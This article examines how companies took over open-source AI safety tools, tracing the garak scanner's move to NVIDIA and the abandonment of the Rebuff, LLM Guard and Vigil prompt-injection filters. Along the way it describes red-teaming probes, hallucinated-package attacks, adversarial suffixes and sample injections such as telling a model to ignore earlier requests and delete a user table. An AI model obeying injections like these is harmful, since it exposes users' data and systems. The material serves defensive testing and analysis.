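# Corporate takeover of academic and single-author AI safety tools

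## What it means for a company to take over a safety tool

Open-source AI safety tools are free programs for testing or protecting AI systems, mostly the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. Many began with one academic or engineer and still depend on that person's time. Sometimes a company takes over such a tool by hiring its author, buying the project, or buying the firm that grew up around it. This can keep the tool going after its author no longer has time for it. It can also give control of a testing tool to a company with an interest in the results, or lead to later versions whose code outsiders can't read or change.

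### What the tools do and why they decay

Most of these tools are either scanners or filters. A scanner attacks a model and records which attacks work. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a scanner that began in academia and moved to the chip maker NVIDIA. Its "probes" send the model up to thousands of hostile prompts in a run, and each probe tests for one kind of failure. One probe asks for malware, and another hides instructions in characters that a human reader can't see. "Detectors" then check the answers, some by searching for a telltale phrase and others with a machine-learning classifier. The final report lists the most successful attacks first.

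A filter runs while the system is in use. It checks the user's message before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user sees it, and blocks or flags whatever looks dangerous.

Both kinds of tool decay without maintenance. The simplest cause is that a model they call is retired. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it. The 82% isn't a breakage rate, because only 40% of the late changes were clearly repairs of something broken, and the sample covers applications in general rather than safety tools. In about 8% of the genuine cases, the program failed silently, catching the error and continuing with an empty or made-up result. A safety filter that uses a retired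 model to judge each message, and treats an error as "nothing found", would let every message through.

According to *Better research software tools to elevate the rate of scientific discovery*, even simple tools for analysing microscope images can depend on dozens of other packages, and a change in any one can force changes in the tool. There is no obvious reason for safety scanners and filters to be different.

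The decay from new attacks is harder to notice. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, explains that a fixed set of tests loses its value because developers patch their models against the known attacks, the test data leaks into training, and attackers move on to something new. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) illustrates the leak with a 2024 benchmark whose security flaws have public write-ups by 2026, so that a newly trained agent scores higher from memory. An unmaintained scanner may therefore run normally but give a model a clean report it doesn't deserve, which is worse than a crash because a crash would alert the user.

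### Why authors stop

Maintaining software is steady work, and universities give people few reasons to do it. Westner, McCloy and colleagues (2025), several of whom maintain the standard neuroscience packages, describe the problem in their field in *Cycling on the Freeway*. Early-career academics are on short contracts. A new package earns its authors a paper, usually at the first release, and after that the employer has little reason to support further development. People who join later don't get the citations. Grants mostly don't solve the problem, because the US National Institutes of Health ranks proposals for continuing old software against proposals for new software, and "Innovation" is one of the criteria. For the neuroscience packages that Westner and colleagues examined, typically only one to three people knew enough of the code to maintain it. *Infrastructure Engineering* (2024)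 adds that maintaining software after a grant runs out directly conflicts with the new work that an academic career demands.

Engineers working alone stop for more ordinary reasons. *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (Linåker, Link and Lumbard, 2024) draws on interviews with ten maintainers (people with authority to accept changes and publish releases) and treats their time as a resource that runs out. It also reviews earlier research that links maintainers' departures to burnout, family events, fading interest and new jobs with no room for open-source work.

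A salary would fix some of this but not all of it. Coelho and Valente (2017), in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, collected reasons for the failure of 104 popular GitHub projects. Lack of time accounted for 18 and lack of interest for another 18. But 27 had lost out to a stronger competitor and 20 were obsolete, and paying the author does nothing for a tool that people no longer need. (One project failed because a company acquired it.)

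In *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025) found that scientific projects lasted longer than similar non-scientific ones. Among the scientific projects, though, newer projects with academic participants had shorter lives, and computer science projects were the shortest-lived of any field. University-built AI safety tools are therefore probably among the less durable scientific projects.

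### What counts as abandoned

A project is abandoned when its core developers have stopped working on it and nobody has replaced them. Core developers are the few people who wrote most of the code and without whom work would stall.

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) measures much the same idea. It starts with the smallest group of developers who are the main authors of at least half the files. The size of that group is the "truck factor", the number of people a truck would have to hit before the project was in serious trouble. A developer counts as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. A project counts as abandoned when everyone in the group has gone, and as having survived if a newcomer later does enough work to enter the group.

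The one-year cutoff is a compromise. Avelino and colleagues tested it on past gaps in developers' work and found that it would have wrongly counted 18% of the developers as gone at some point. *Myth* (2024) cites research on 18 projects where every core developer took at least one break and those who left had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back. So a quiet project may just be slow, with fixes arriving late but somebody still accepting them.

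A project may also stop changing because it is finished. Seventeen developers told Coelho and Valente that their projects were complete, and one explained that his relied only on very stable parts of Unix and on the version-control program git. A safety tool can hardly be finished in this sense while models and attacks keep changing, although a small component might be.

An archived repository is one whose owner has made the code read-only. GitHub's *Archiving repositories* explains that the owner can reverse this and that other people can still fork the project, which means making a separate copy and developing that. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, has its own archive marker. PyPI (2025) says the marker signals that users should expect no more updates, though they can still install the package. Archiving is decent evidence of abandonment, but one often occurs without the other.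 Panter and Eisty (2026), in *MALTA*, cite a survey in which the most common reasons for archiving were that an alternative had superseded the project or that it had evolved into a successor. *Revealing the value of Repository Centrality in lifespan prediction* (2024) notes that some owners announce a project's end only in its description or README, its introductory file, without archiving the repository.

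The number of projects that count as abandoned therefore depends heavily on the test. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) uses the loosest one, which counts any package without a release in twelve months, but concedes that it overestimates abandonment and includes completed packages. Panter and Eisty calculate a score instead of a yes-or-no answer, with most of the weight on recent code changes and on how maintainers handle outside contributions. Under PyPI's much stricter *Name Retention* policy, a project counts as abandoned only if its owner is unreachable, has published nothing for twelve months and has shown no activity on the project's home page. A project whose maintainer answers an email therefore doesn't qualify, even if the maintainer never changes the code again.

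### Four routes into a company

A takeover is a company's gaining control of a tool's repository and releases. Four kinds of deal lead there, or seem to:

- **The company hires the author and the tool moves too.** The repository goes to the company's account and maintenance becomes part of the author's job.
- **The company hires the author and the tool stays behind.** The author may carry on in the evenings, or may have no time or no permission to.
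- **The company buys the project.** It gets the repository, the name and whatever rights the author can sell, and the author may or may not come along.
- **The company buys the firm around the tool.** If the author has already founded a start-up, the buyer gets its staff, its customers and its rights in the code in a single deal.

Hiring a tool's author without the tool is not a takeover, because the company does not control the tool afterwards. It can look like one from outside, since a well-known developer joins a large company, but it can cause the tool to be abandoned, which a real takeover might have prevented.

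Authors can also give a tool to a foundation, or put it under a fiscal sponsor, a non-profit that handles a project's money. Littauer, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *10 quick tips for making your software outlive your job*, call this a "neutral home", where no single research organisation owns the software. They also warn that acceptance is slow, that the option exists only in some countries, and that the copyright may remain with the institution that paid for the work. The foundations themselves tend to have corporate sponsors, according to *Infrastructure Engineering*, but no one company decides what goes into the next release. A neutral home doesn't by itself pay anyone to fix bugs, which is the main thing an employer can offer.

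### What the new owner controls

Control of a tool comes in several pieces, and different people can hold them.

The repository is the easiest part of a tool to hand over. According to GitHub's *Transferring a repository*, the new owner can immediately manage the code, releases and settings. The project's stars (users' bookmarks) move with it, and old links redirect to the new address, which means many users won't notice the transfer.

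Control of a tool's repository doesn't include control of its package name, which determines what people get when they type the usual install command. Without the name, a company can't send updates to existing users. In *A case PEP 541 does not seem to cover*, a developer describes maintaining a project whose original creator had died. He had the code and permission to upload releases, but the creator was still the only person with full control of the name on PyPI. PyPI won't reassign a name against the wishes of an owner it can reach, although it may do so because of a trademark or other legal claim.

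A tool's trademark is worth having even when its code is open source. Open-source licences sometimes expressly exclude trademarks from the rights they grant, according to a licence guide from Carnegie Mellon University, so people who fork a tool may need a new name for it.

Copyright determines who can change the licence. It often belongs to a university or an employer, so the author may have less to sell than the buyer expects.

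If only two people understand a tool's code and one company pays both, that company sets the tool's direction, regardless of who formally controls it.

The licence determines what a new owner may do with the code. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0 (which garak uses), lets anyone reuse the code, including in a closed product, as Producing OSS's *Aspects of Licenses* explains. A company can therefore do this without taking over the tool. A copyleft licence such as the GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same open terms.

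Copyleft offers limited protection against a buyer, because its conditions bind the people who receive the code and not the copyright holder. According to a standard guide quoted in a 2019 message on a Debian mailing list, the holder can't revoke rights already granted under the GPL but can release the same work under different terms. So a company that acquires the whole copyright can relicense a copyleft tool and close later versions. If outside contributors still own their pieces, the company needs their agreement or has to rewrite those parts. If the tool has a permissive licence, the company can build a closed version without asking anyone. In both cases the versions already published stay open and anyone may fork them, though a fork needs somebody willing to maintain it.

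Openness means both free access to a tool's code and outsiders' ability to influence its development. A company can keep all the code under the Apache 2.0 licence but stop answering outside contributors, who then lose that influence even though they can still use the code.

A testing tool is neutral if its owner has no stake in the results, and no licence can guarantee that. If a model developer buys a scanner that people use to compare models, the scanner stops being neutral on the day of the sale, even if no one has changed a test. The sale doesn't make the results false, and the developer may run the scanner scrupulously, but users now have to trust the developer or check the results themselves, which is easier when the code is open.

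### What "rescue" claims

Calling a takeover a rescue implies that the tool is actively maintained and that it would have been abandoned without the company. Accepted fixes and new releases show whether the tool is maintained. A new owner alone is weak evidence. Coelho and Valente followed two failed projects whose new maintainers contributed only minor changes. Whether the tool would have been abandoned can't be checked the same way, because the takeover did happen.

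In an invented example, a postdoc named Piotr writes a scanner called Sieve and makes about forty changes to it a month for two years. In the spring, the rate falls to three a month. His contract ends in June, and in September a cloud company hires him and moves Sieve to its own account. By Christmas, Sieve has a new release every two weeks. The company says it saved Sieve, and the chart of monthly changes appears to support that claim.

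The same chart fits other explanations, and Piotr himself may not know which is right. Perhaps he slowed down in the spring because he was already interviewing at the company, in which case the takeover caused the dip it is credited with ending. Perhaps a university had also offered him a job and would have let him keep working on Sieve. Two users had been sending him good fixes all winter, and one of them might have taken over if he had asked. Or perhaps nobody would have taken over, and Sieve would have broken for good the next time a provider retired a model.

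The best evidence of whether a tool would have survived without the company comes from before the company's offer. A failed public search for a new maintainer would be strong evidence that it would not have survived, as would a README notice that work had ended. A few months without activity are much weaker evidence, because core developers often come back. Comparing many taken-over tools with similar ones that no company wanted would also help, but companies don't choose at random. They presumably pick tools that already have users, and some of those users might have kept the tool going themselves.

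## How garak moved to NVIDIA and what changed

garak is a real case that looks a good deal like Piotr's. An academic wrote a scanner, a large company hired him, and some time later the repository moved to the company's account. The academic is Leon Derczynski of the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU), and the company is NVIDIA. garak has been open from the start, so there is a public record of its releases and changes from both before and after the move.

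### How a scan works

Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a widely used program that sends packets to a network and works out from the replies what is running there. garak similarly sends prompts to a language model and draws conclusions from its replies.

A "generator" is garak's connection to the system under test. That system can be a commercial model, a model on the user's own laptop, or any Python function that takes text and returns text. Probes send it hostile prompts, and detectors score its answers. "Buffs" change the prompts before they reach the system, for example by paraphrasing or re-encoding them, which helps show whether a defence works against only one wording. The "harness" runs the process. It selects which probes to use and passes each answer to the right detectors.

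Chatbots that write code sometimes import a package that doesn't exist, and one of garak's probes tests for this. Erick Galinkin, an NVIDIA researcher who works on garak, explained the danger in an interview with South (2024), *Safeguarding the Future Of AI Meets Cybersecurity With Erick Galinkin*. An attacker who notices the invented name can publish malware under it on PyPI, and the next programmer who follows the chatbot's advice will install it.

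A run of this probe has four steps:

1. The user types a command with the name of the target and the name of the probe. The harness loads the probe and looks up which detectors go with it.
2. The probe sends its prompts, which ask for code. garak collects several answers to each one, because a model may answer the same prompt well the first time and badly the second. The default is five, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the project's current README.
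3. The detector looks up the packages in each answer on PyPI. An answer fails if it uses a package that isn't there.
4. garak works out the share of answers that failed and prints it. It also saves every prompt and answer, so the user can check the failures by hand.

Suppose the probe has 40 prompts (an invented number). If the model answers each one five times, there are 200 answers, and if 12 of those use a package that doesn't exist, the failure rate is 6%.

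garak also marks the result FAIL if even one answer was bad, so the mark depends heavily on how many answers garak collects. A model that invents a package in 0.5% of its answers has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 200 answers (1 − 0.995^200) and an 87% chance in 400. The failure rate should come out near 0.5% either way, so it's the better number to compare.

The lookup, at least as the 2024 paper describes it, misses the most dangerous case. Once an attacker has registered a name the model invented, the package exists on PyPI and the answer passes.

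### From parental leave to NVIDIA's account

Derczynski wrote garak during parental leave, according to the university news item *ITU-forsker udvikler software til at sikre store sprogmodeller* (Jensen, 2024). The open-source project index Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to 10 May 2023 in its entry *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. The first release followed on 12 June, according to piwheels, a site that rebuilds Python packages for small computers.

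That release came out under the GPL, a copyleft licence. The PyPI page for the first version, *garak, an llm vulnerability scanner*, has the footer "© GPLv3 2023 Leon Derczynski". Six weeks later Derczynski switched to Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. The PyPI page for a version from 25 July 2023, *garak, an LLM vulnerability scanner*, still has the GPL footer, and the page for the version of 26 July has an Apache one. The two pages are otherwise almost identical, and neither contains an explanation of the change.

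The switch to a permissive licence came sixteen months before the repository moved, and there is no evidence that NVIDIA was involved. A company that wants to build on a tool will usually prefer a permissive licence, but an author who wanted companies to use his scanner would have had the same reason to choose one. Derczynski probably didn't need anyone's permission, unless ITU had a claim to the code, because the project was eleven weeks old and the footer had only his name in it.

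The license switch changed what a company could gain by taking over garak, because any company could now put the code into a closed product without asking. According to the project's home page, many companies have built successful products on it. NVIDIA therefore didn't need to hire Derczynski to get the code. Hiring him gave the company his time and, later, control of the repository.

NVIDIA had hired Derczynski by June 2024, when the garak paper listed it as his first affiliation, ahead of ITU and the University of Washington, but the exact date isn't clear. Two of his four co-authors, Galinkin and Jeffrey Martin, were also at NVIDIA. The connection may go back to December 2023. The release notes for that month, in Safety CLI's copy, thank Galinkin for contributions and announce that garak can now test NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source filter. They don't show who employed Galinkin or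 Derczynski at the time.

In June 2024, Galinkin told South that the repository was still in Derczynski's personal account and "hasn't been moved to an nvidia repo yet", which suggests that NVIDIA already planned to move it. The repository moved that November. The December 2024 README, on NVIDIA's account, has instructions for earlier users to point their copies at the new address.

### Upkeep before and after the move

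The figures usually quoted for open-source projects rose steeply. Those in the table come from Ecosyste.ms for March 2024, the security company Snyk for early 2025, Ecosyste.ms again for May 2025, and Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak* for autumn 2026. The move happened between the dates of the first two columns.

| | March 2024 | Early 2025 | May 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 736 | 3,011 | 4,420 | about 10,000 |
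| Forks | 82 | 256 | 436 | about 1,500 |
| Contributors | no figure | 30 | no figure | 99 |
| Open issues | 273 | no figure | 351 | no figure |

Stars are poor evidence that a project is maintained. Adding one takes a click and few people remove one later, so a project can keep gaining them long after its author has stopped fixing it. garak's stars also quadrupled between March 2024 and early 2025, and for most of that time the repository was still in Derczynski's account.

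The contributor count has a similar flaw, because it includes everyone who has ever had a change accepted and so can hardly fall. Still, the rise from 30 to 99 means that about 70 new people had changes accepted into garak in under two years, so somebody must have been reviewing their work.

The number of open issues is harder to interpret. A growing list might mean that maintainers are falling behind, that more people are using the tool and reporting problems, or that the maintainers have more plans. In GitHub's *Issues*, a copy of garak's list from June 2024, Derczynski had opened the two newest entries himself, and one was a four-part task to add information to the probes. The release notes on SourceForge include an automatic process for closing inactive issues, which he added in the summer of 2025, so a later drop in the number may only mean that nobody had commented on some issues for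 a while.

The release record is more useful, and it shows that releases became somewhat less frequent under NVIDIA. piwheels lists 24 releases from June 2023 to the end of October 2024, just before the move. Nine of these corrected a version that was already out, which leaves 15 proper releases in a little under 17 months. By May 2026, depscope, a site that scores the health of packages, counted 36 versions in all, which leaves only about 12 for the 18 months after the move, including corrections. The slower pace isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a young program often needs many quick releases, while an older one can save up its changes for a few large ones.

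Merged changes (those a maintainer has accepted into the code) don't show a jump either. The notes for the release of 20 December 2023 list 16 changes merged since the release of 8 December. Derczynski wrote 13 of them, Galinkin wrote two, and a contributor with the username drazvan wrote the connection to NeMo Guardrails. In autumn 2026, maintainers merged 45 changes in 61 days, or roughly 0.7 a day, compared with 1.3 a day in those twelve days of December 2023. The comparison is unfair to NVIDIA, because the December period looks like a burst of work before the holidays, and because one change may be a new probe and another a refreshed list of model names. Still, it doesn't support the idea that work on garak sped up.

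GitHub's numbering allows a rougher check over a longer period. Issues and proposed changes share one sequence of numbers, and garak's had reached about 389 in December 2023, 727 in early June 2024 and about 1,278 by July 2025. That makes about 60 new items a month in the first interval and about 40 a month in the second, which includes the move. The count covers every item opened, whether or not anyone finished the work, and includes Derczynski's own to-do entries. At most, it shows that activity around the repository didn't surge when NVIDIA took over.

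The best evidence of upkeep is the tool itself, which has kept up with new models and attacks. The README's example command tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo in December 2024, but had changed to gpt-5-nano by version 0.18.0, current in December 2026. The newer version also runs on Windows and supports Python up to 3.14, where the older one stopped at 3.12. The number of probes has grown from nearly 120 in August 2024, by NVIDIA's count, to more than 190.

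Some of the new probes test for kinds of failure that few people worried about in 2023. Version 0.15.0 added one that attacks over several turns of conversation and another that targets the tools available to a software agent, according to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools. Garak now also has probes that use images and audio. Two years after the move, it is still being developed, unlike many tools of its age.

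### Why the record can't isolate NVIDIA's effect

Demand for tools like garak grew greatly over the same period. Few companies had a chatbot to test in early 2023, and a great many did by 2026. More users bring more stars, bug reports and fixes, whoever owns the repository, so some of the growth after November 2024 would have happened without the move to NVIDIA.

The usual remedy is to compare garak with a similar scanner that stayed independent. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that garak went from 20 merged changes a month to 30, while the independent scanner went from 12 to 20. garak gained ten and the other gained eight, so NVIDIA could take credit for only two. But garak grew by 50% and the other by 67%, so in percentage terms the takeover would seem to have held garak back. Which comparison is right depends on whether rising demand adds the same number of changes to every project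 or multiplies the number each already has, and two projects aren't enough to tell.

A good comparison is also hard to find. PyRIT, the similar framework that Galinkin mentioned to South, belongs to Microsoft, so it can't serve as an independent comparison. Small independent scanners presumably had fewer users than garak from the start. Since companies don't pick tools at random, garak may already have been growing faster than the rest when NVIDIA took an interest.

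November 2024, when the repository moved, is probably the wrong dividing line. NVIDIA was already paying Derczynski by June 2024, and Jensen reported in September that Derczynski was maintaining garak with a team there. The release notes from around that time, which Safety CLI also keeps, show Derczynski, Galinkin and a contributor called jmartin-tech (apparently Martin) writing most of the changes. So for at least five months before the move, NVIDIA's staff did much of the work on garak. Comparing the months before and after November 2024 mostly shows the effect of changing the repository's address. Measuring the effect of NVIDIA's money would require comparing the periods before and after the hiring, but the hiring date is unknown.

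### Was it a rescue?

Garak was under active development before it moved to NVIDIA. In August 2024, Derczynski and Galinkin demonstrated it at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. The conference listing, which the presenters presumably wrote, describes an active repository and a chat group with more than 300 members, and names NVIDIA and Microsoft among garak's users. It still linked to Derczynski's own account. New versions came out eleven days before the demonstration and four days after it.

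The evidence better supports calling the hiring a rescue. garak had 12 releases in its first six and a half weeks, up to 27 July 2023, and then none for 110 days. The gap would make sense if Derczynski's academic leave had ended and he had gone back to teaching. Releases resumed on 14 November, and Galinkin was contributing within weeks. If NVIDIA hired Derczynski that autumn, his salary there may be why releases resumed.

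But Derczynski may have been preparing a larger version during the gap, or he may have been changing jobs, in which case NVIDIA would have caused the pause that it seems to have ended. The pause also lasted less than a third of the year that Avelino and colleagues require before they count a developer as gone. Garak developed quickly once releases resumed. The README described 12 families of probe in July 2023 and 18 by March 2024, when he still controlled the repository.

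It is harder to guess what might have happened in later years. garak depended heavily on one person. An undated count by Ecosyste.ms credits a single contributor, presumably Derczynski, with about 74% of its 1,287 recorded changes. If he had lost interest or run out of time, someone else would have had to learn a large and fast-changing program. Subho Majumdar, a co-author of the paper who worked at a different company, Vijil, might have taken it on, as might others outside NVIDIA who depended on the scanner, but it's impossible to know whether any of them would have.

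NVIDIA deserves credit for letting Derczynski bring garak with him. When a company hired the person who wrote Vigil, another tool of this kind, Vigil did not move too. NVIDIA could easily have hired Derczynski to do something else, but it made garak part of his job and gave him colleagues to share the work. This removed a risk that the hiring itself had created, so it may be fairer to say that NVIDIA avoided ending the project than that it saved it.

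NVIDIA also has its own reasons to maintain garak. In June 2025 it published a separate version of the scanner for its Evals Factory, a collection of evaluation tools, according to piwheels' *nvidia-eval-factory-garak*. If a company relies on a tool internally, that is probably a better guarantee of maintenance than a promise, but it lasts only as long as NVIDIA needs garak.

### Who controls garak now

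NVIDIA owns the account that holds the repository, so it can decide who can accept changes. Derczynski seems to be in charge day to day. His NVIDIA staff page describes him as heading garak "with the NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails team". The README invites anyone to send in changes but doesn't explain who approves them or how they decide.

Outsiders get changes accepted into garak. Shortly before the move, a contributor called rgstephens fixed two faults in its connection to Rasa, a system for building chatbots. The notes for July 2025 list several first-time contributors, though some may be NVIDIA employees, since the notes give only usernames. Having a fix accepted is a modest kind of influence, and it doesn't show whether an outsider could persuade the maintainers to drop a probe that NVIDIA liked or add one that made NVIDIA look bad.

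Releases depend on fewer people. depscope counted just one account with the right to publish garak on PyPI. Version 0.18.0 also has no provenance record, which would let users verify where the package came from and how its publisher built it. Many reputable packages lack one too, but without it, people who install garak in the usual way are trusting whoever holds that account to upload the same code that is public on GitHub.

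It is unclear who owns garak's copyright. In December 2024, just after the move, the README's footer was "© 2023- Leon Derczynski", and it is still the same two years later. Derczynski may have kept the copyright when the repository moved, but it could equally be that nobody has updated the footer. Regardless of the footer, NVIDIA may own the newer code as his employer, and other contributors may own their parts. This hardly matters for most users, because the Apache licence covers them whoever owns the copyright.

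garak's public face has changed gradually. In December 2024, users with questions still wrote to Derczynski at an address belonging to the project. They now write to one at NVIDIA. The project's home page remains separate from the company's site. It describes garak as "currently backed by NVIDIA", adds that this will continue, and explains that garak has no home page at NVIDIA because it is "a research-led project".

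The phrase "research-led" has some basis. Garak's maintainers publish research on the problems it tests for, including a 2025 study of invented packages by Derczynski, Galinkin, Martin and Arjun Krishna, listed in dblp's bibliography *Leon Derczynski*. A team that wants to publish has some incentive to build tests that other researchers will respect. But the phrase describes how people at NVIDIA currently run the project, and NVIDIA could change that. No outside body has a say, as a foundation would if Derczynski had given garak to one.

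### NVIDIA's stake in the results

Garak can test NVIDIA's own products, which include models offered through its NIM service and a filter called NeMo Guardrails. The scanner's maintainers work alongside the team that builds the filter. Garak is therefore no longer strictly neutral, which raises the usual concerns about a company testing its own products.

NVIDIA mainly sells chips, and many of the companies whose models garak tests are its customers, so it has less to gain than a model developer would from making a particular rival look unsafe. It does have an incentive to promote its own filter, NeMo Guardrails. If garak reports that models fail badly on their own but do well behind the filter, people have a reason to adopt it. A user who suspects bias should probably check those comparisons first.

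garak's support for NVIDIA's products isn't a result of the takeover, at least in the narrow sense. The connection to NeMo Guardrails dates from eleven months before the repository moved, and the paper of June 2024 already includes NIM among the supported systems. Nor has NVIDIA narrowed the scanner to its own products. The first release could test models from OpenAI and Cohere, and the current one also connects to Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and IBM's watsonx. This is reassuring about openness but says less about fairness, because a scanner that was biased against rivals would also need to be able to test them.

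Any bias would more likely be in the defaults. garak runs only its "active" probes unless the user asks for others, so whoever chooses the active probes decides what most users test for. The report can also group results by different lists of risks, and Derczynski and colleagues warn that the choice of list changes the headline results. Some time after December 2024, the maintainers cut the default number of answers per prompt from ten to five. For the model in the earlier example, which invents a package in 0.5% of its answers, that would lower the chance of a FAIL from 87% to 63%. The cut applies to every model, and the obvious reason for it is that a scan with half as many answers is faster and cheaper. But it shows that an owner could change the results considerably without changing any probes.

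There is no public evidence that NVIDIA has tilted any of this in its own favour, but it is not clear that anyone has looked. garak is easy to investigate because its code is open and PyPI still has versions from before the move. Derczynski also told Jensen that every attack in garak was already public before the tool used it. An outsider could run an old version and a new one on the same models, some from NVIDIA and some from its rivals, with and without NeMo Guardrails. If the scores of NVIDIA's products improved much more than the others' between the two versions, the outsider could then check which probes or defaults had changed and who had approved the changes.

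## How Rebuff, LLM Guard and Vigil stopped being maintained

Two years after garak moved to NVIDIA, its maintainers are still adding probes, but the owners of three other tools from 2023, Rebuff, LLM Guard and Vigil, no longer work on them. These three are filters rather than scanners. Protect AI, a Seattle start-up selling security products for machine learning, took over Rebuff and LLM Guard. Vigil stayed in its author's account while he worked for a company with a rival product.

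All three filters look for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gets a language model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. *Rebuff* (Pienaar and Anver, 2023) gives the example of an application that turns plain English into database queries. A user asks for the ten people with the most points and adds code that requests usernames and passwords. If the model copies that code into its query, the user gets other people's passwords.

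### Rebuff

Willem Pienaar and Shahram Anver appear to be Rebuff's authors. They presented it in May 2023 on the blog of LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to 24 April of that year, in an account called "woop". Rebuff makes four checks:

1. A set of rules scores the message for wording that is typical of attacks.
2. A separate language model reads the message and judges whether it is an attack.
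3. Rebuff converts the message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the list with those of earlier attacks in a database.
4. Rebuff adds a secret "canary" word to the developer's instructions. The word should never appear in the model's answer. If it does, the user has probably tricked the model into revealing its instructions, and Rebuff adds the user's message to the database of attacks.

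Pienaar and Anver tested Rebuff with a message that told the model to ignore earlier requests and delete a table of users. Rebuff's first three checks gave the message scores of 0.75, 1.0 and 0.81, where 1 is the most suspicious. Pienaar and Anver also warned that Rebuff was at an early stage and that they couldn't guarantee it for real products.

Protect AI acquired Rebuff in July 2023, when the project was about three months old, according to Dark Reading's *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source* (2023). Protect AI was still developing it that October. The article doesn't mention Pienaar or Anver, who created Rebuff, so the company may have bought the project without hiring them.

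Rebuff's last release, version 0.1.1, came out in January 2024, and the last recorded code change was on 7 August that year. Four of the eight items on the roadmap were still open, including a mode that would run entirely on the user's own machines and a set of rules against adversarial suffixes, which are strings of odd-looking text that make a model drop its refusals. Protect AI archived the repository on 16 May 2025, according to Cankurt's page *Rebuff* on the review site AppSec Santa.

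### LLM Guard

LLM Guard began in July 2023 at Laiyer AI, a start-up founded by Neal Swaelens and Oleksandr Yaremchuk. It is a set of small checks that developers can combine. Cankurt, in *LLM Guard*, counts 15 checks for messages sent to the model and 20 for its answers. One replaces names and card numbers with placeholders before the message reaches the model, and another restores them in the answer. Others look for passwords, abusive language or malicious links. The check for prompt injection uses a trained classifier that runs on the developer's own machines, whereas Rebuff needs an OpenAI account.

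Protect AI announced on 31 January 2024 that it had bought Laiyer AI. The announcement, Protect AI (2024), reports 13,000 downloads of the LLM Guard library in 30 days and 2.5 million downloads of its classifiers. A line under the headline gives the 2.5 million as downloads of the tool itself, which makes it look almost 200 times as popular. The deal brought Protect AI two new employees, according to GeekWire's *Seattle startup Protect AI acquires Laiyer AI, makers of LLM Guard*. They were presumably the two founders.

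Protect AI planned a paid version of LLM Guard from the start. VentureBeat's *Protect AI expands efforts to secure LLMs with open source acquisition* reported that the company's president, Daryan Dehghanpisheh, said the core would stay open source and the paid version would have better performance and extra features for large companies. Protect AI had just built a paid product, Guardian, on ModelScan, its free program for finding malicious code in model files. LLM Guard's founders also had commercial plans before the sale. In Help Net Security's *LLM Guard*, Yaremchuk said they would release a cloud version within about a month.

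Work on the free version of LLM Guard slowed within a year of the purchase. Version 0.3.15 dates from about August 2024, according to Snyk's *llm-guard*. In early February 2025, RepositoryStats' *protectai / llm-guard* showed no code changes in the previous three months. The last version, 0.3.16, was released that May.

Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, announced in April 2025 that it would buy Protect AI, and completed the purchase on 22 July. Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the repository on 13 October, and Protect AI's GitHub page listed an update to it on 15 December, but neither led to a release.

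The LLM Guard repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. The exact date comes from *LLM Guard Is Archived* by Ben, who writes for Grepture, which sells a competing product. Cankurt independently lists the project as archived in October 2026. According to Cankurt, Protect AI announced in a notice that it no longer maintains LLM Guard or its classifiers, but Cankurt reports no reason for the decision.

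### Vigil

Adam Swanda, a security researcher, started Vigil on 4 September 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. It works much like Rebuff, with a database of known attacks, canary words and a set of rules, but it also has a trained classifier. When enough of its checks flag a message as an attack, Vigil can add it to the database automatically.

In Help Net Security's *Vigil*, published around 1 December 2023, Swanda described the tool as "More 'whats possible' than anything I'd expect to be used directly in production". He also planned to keep working on it, and mentioned a program for measuring its false alarms and research on attacks hidden in images. The last release came on 31 December 2023, according to RepositoryStats, and the last recorded code change on 31 January 2024.

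Swanda worked for Robust Intelligence, which sold AI Firewall. In the README (GitHub, *Security scanner for LLM prompts*), he refers anyone who wants an "enterprise-ready AI firewall" to "my employer". That sentence was in the README when the changes stopped, so Robust Intelligence must have hired him by 31 January 2024. The company published its *AI Cyber Threat Intelligence Roundup* (2024) the next day, and Cisco's page *Adam Swanda* lists him as the author.

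It isn't clear whether he already worked there when he started Vigil. If he joined in the autumn, the new job is an obvious reason for stopping. If he was already there, Vigil was a side project that he dropped after five months for some other reason.

### Which explanations fit the dates

| | Rebuff | LLM Guard | Vigil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository created | 24 April 2023 | 27 July 2023 | 4 September 2023 |
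| Protect AI took over | July 2023 | January 2024 | never |
| Last release | January 2024 | May 2025 | 31 December 2023 |
| Last recorded update | 7 August 2024 | 15 December 2025 | 31 January 2024 |
| Archived | 16 May 2025 | 9 July 2026 | not by March 2025 |

Protect AI's sale to Palo Alto Networks can't explain why work on Rebuff stopped, because the last code change came eight months before Palo Alto announced the deal. The sale might explain why Protect AI archived Rebuff when it did, between the announcement and the completion. In the same week as the archiving, somebody changed LLM Guard's repository and the one that holds general files for Protect AI's GitHub account. That looks a bit like Protect AI tidying its public code before the new owner took over, though it could be a coincidence.

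LLM Guard went about nine months without a release before May 2025, and most of that gap came before the Palo Alto deal was announced. Ben connects the tool's decline to the deal and says development slowed through 2025 and early 2026, but the slowdown began earlier. The sale is a better explanation for the archiving, although Palo Alto had owned Protect AI for almost a year by then.

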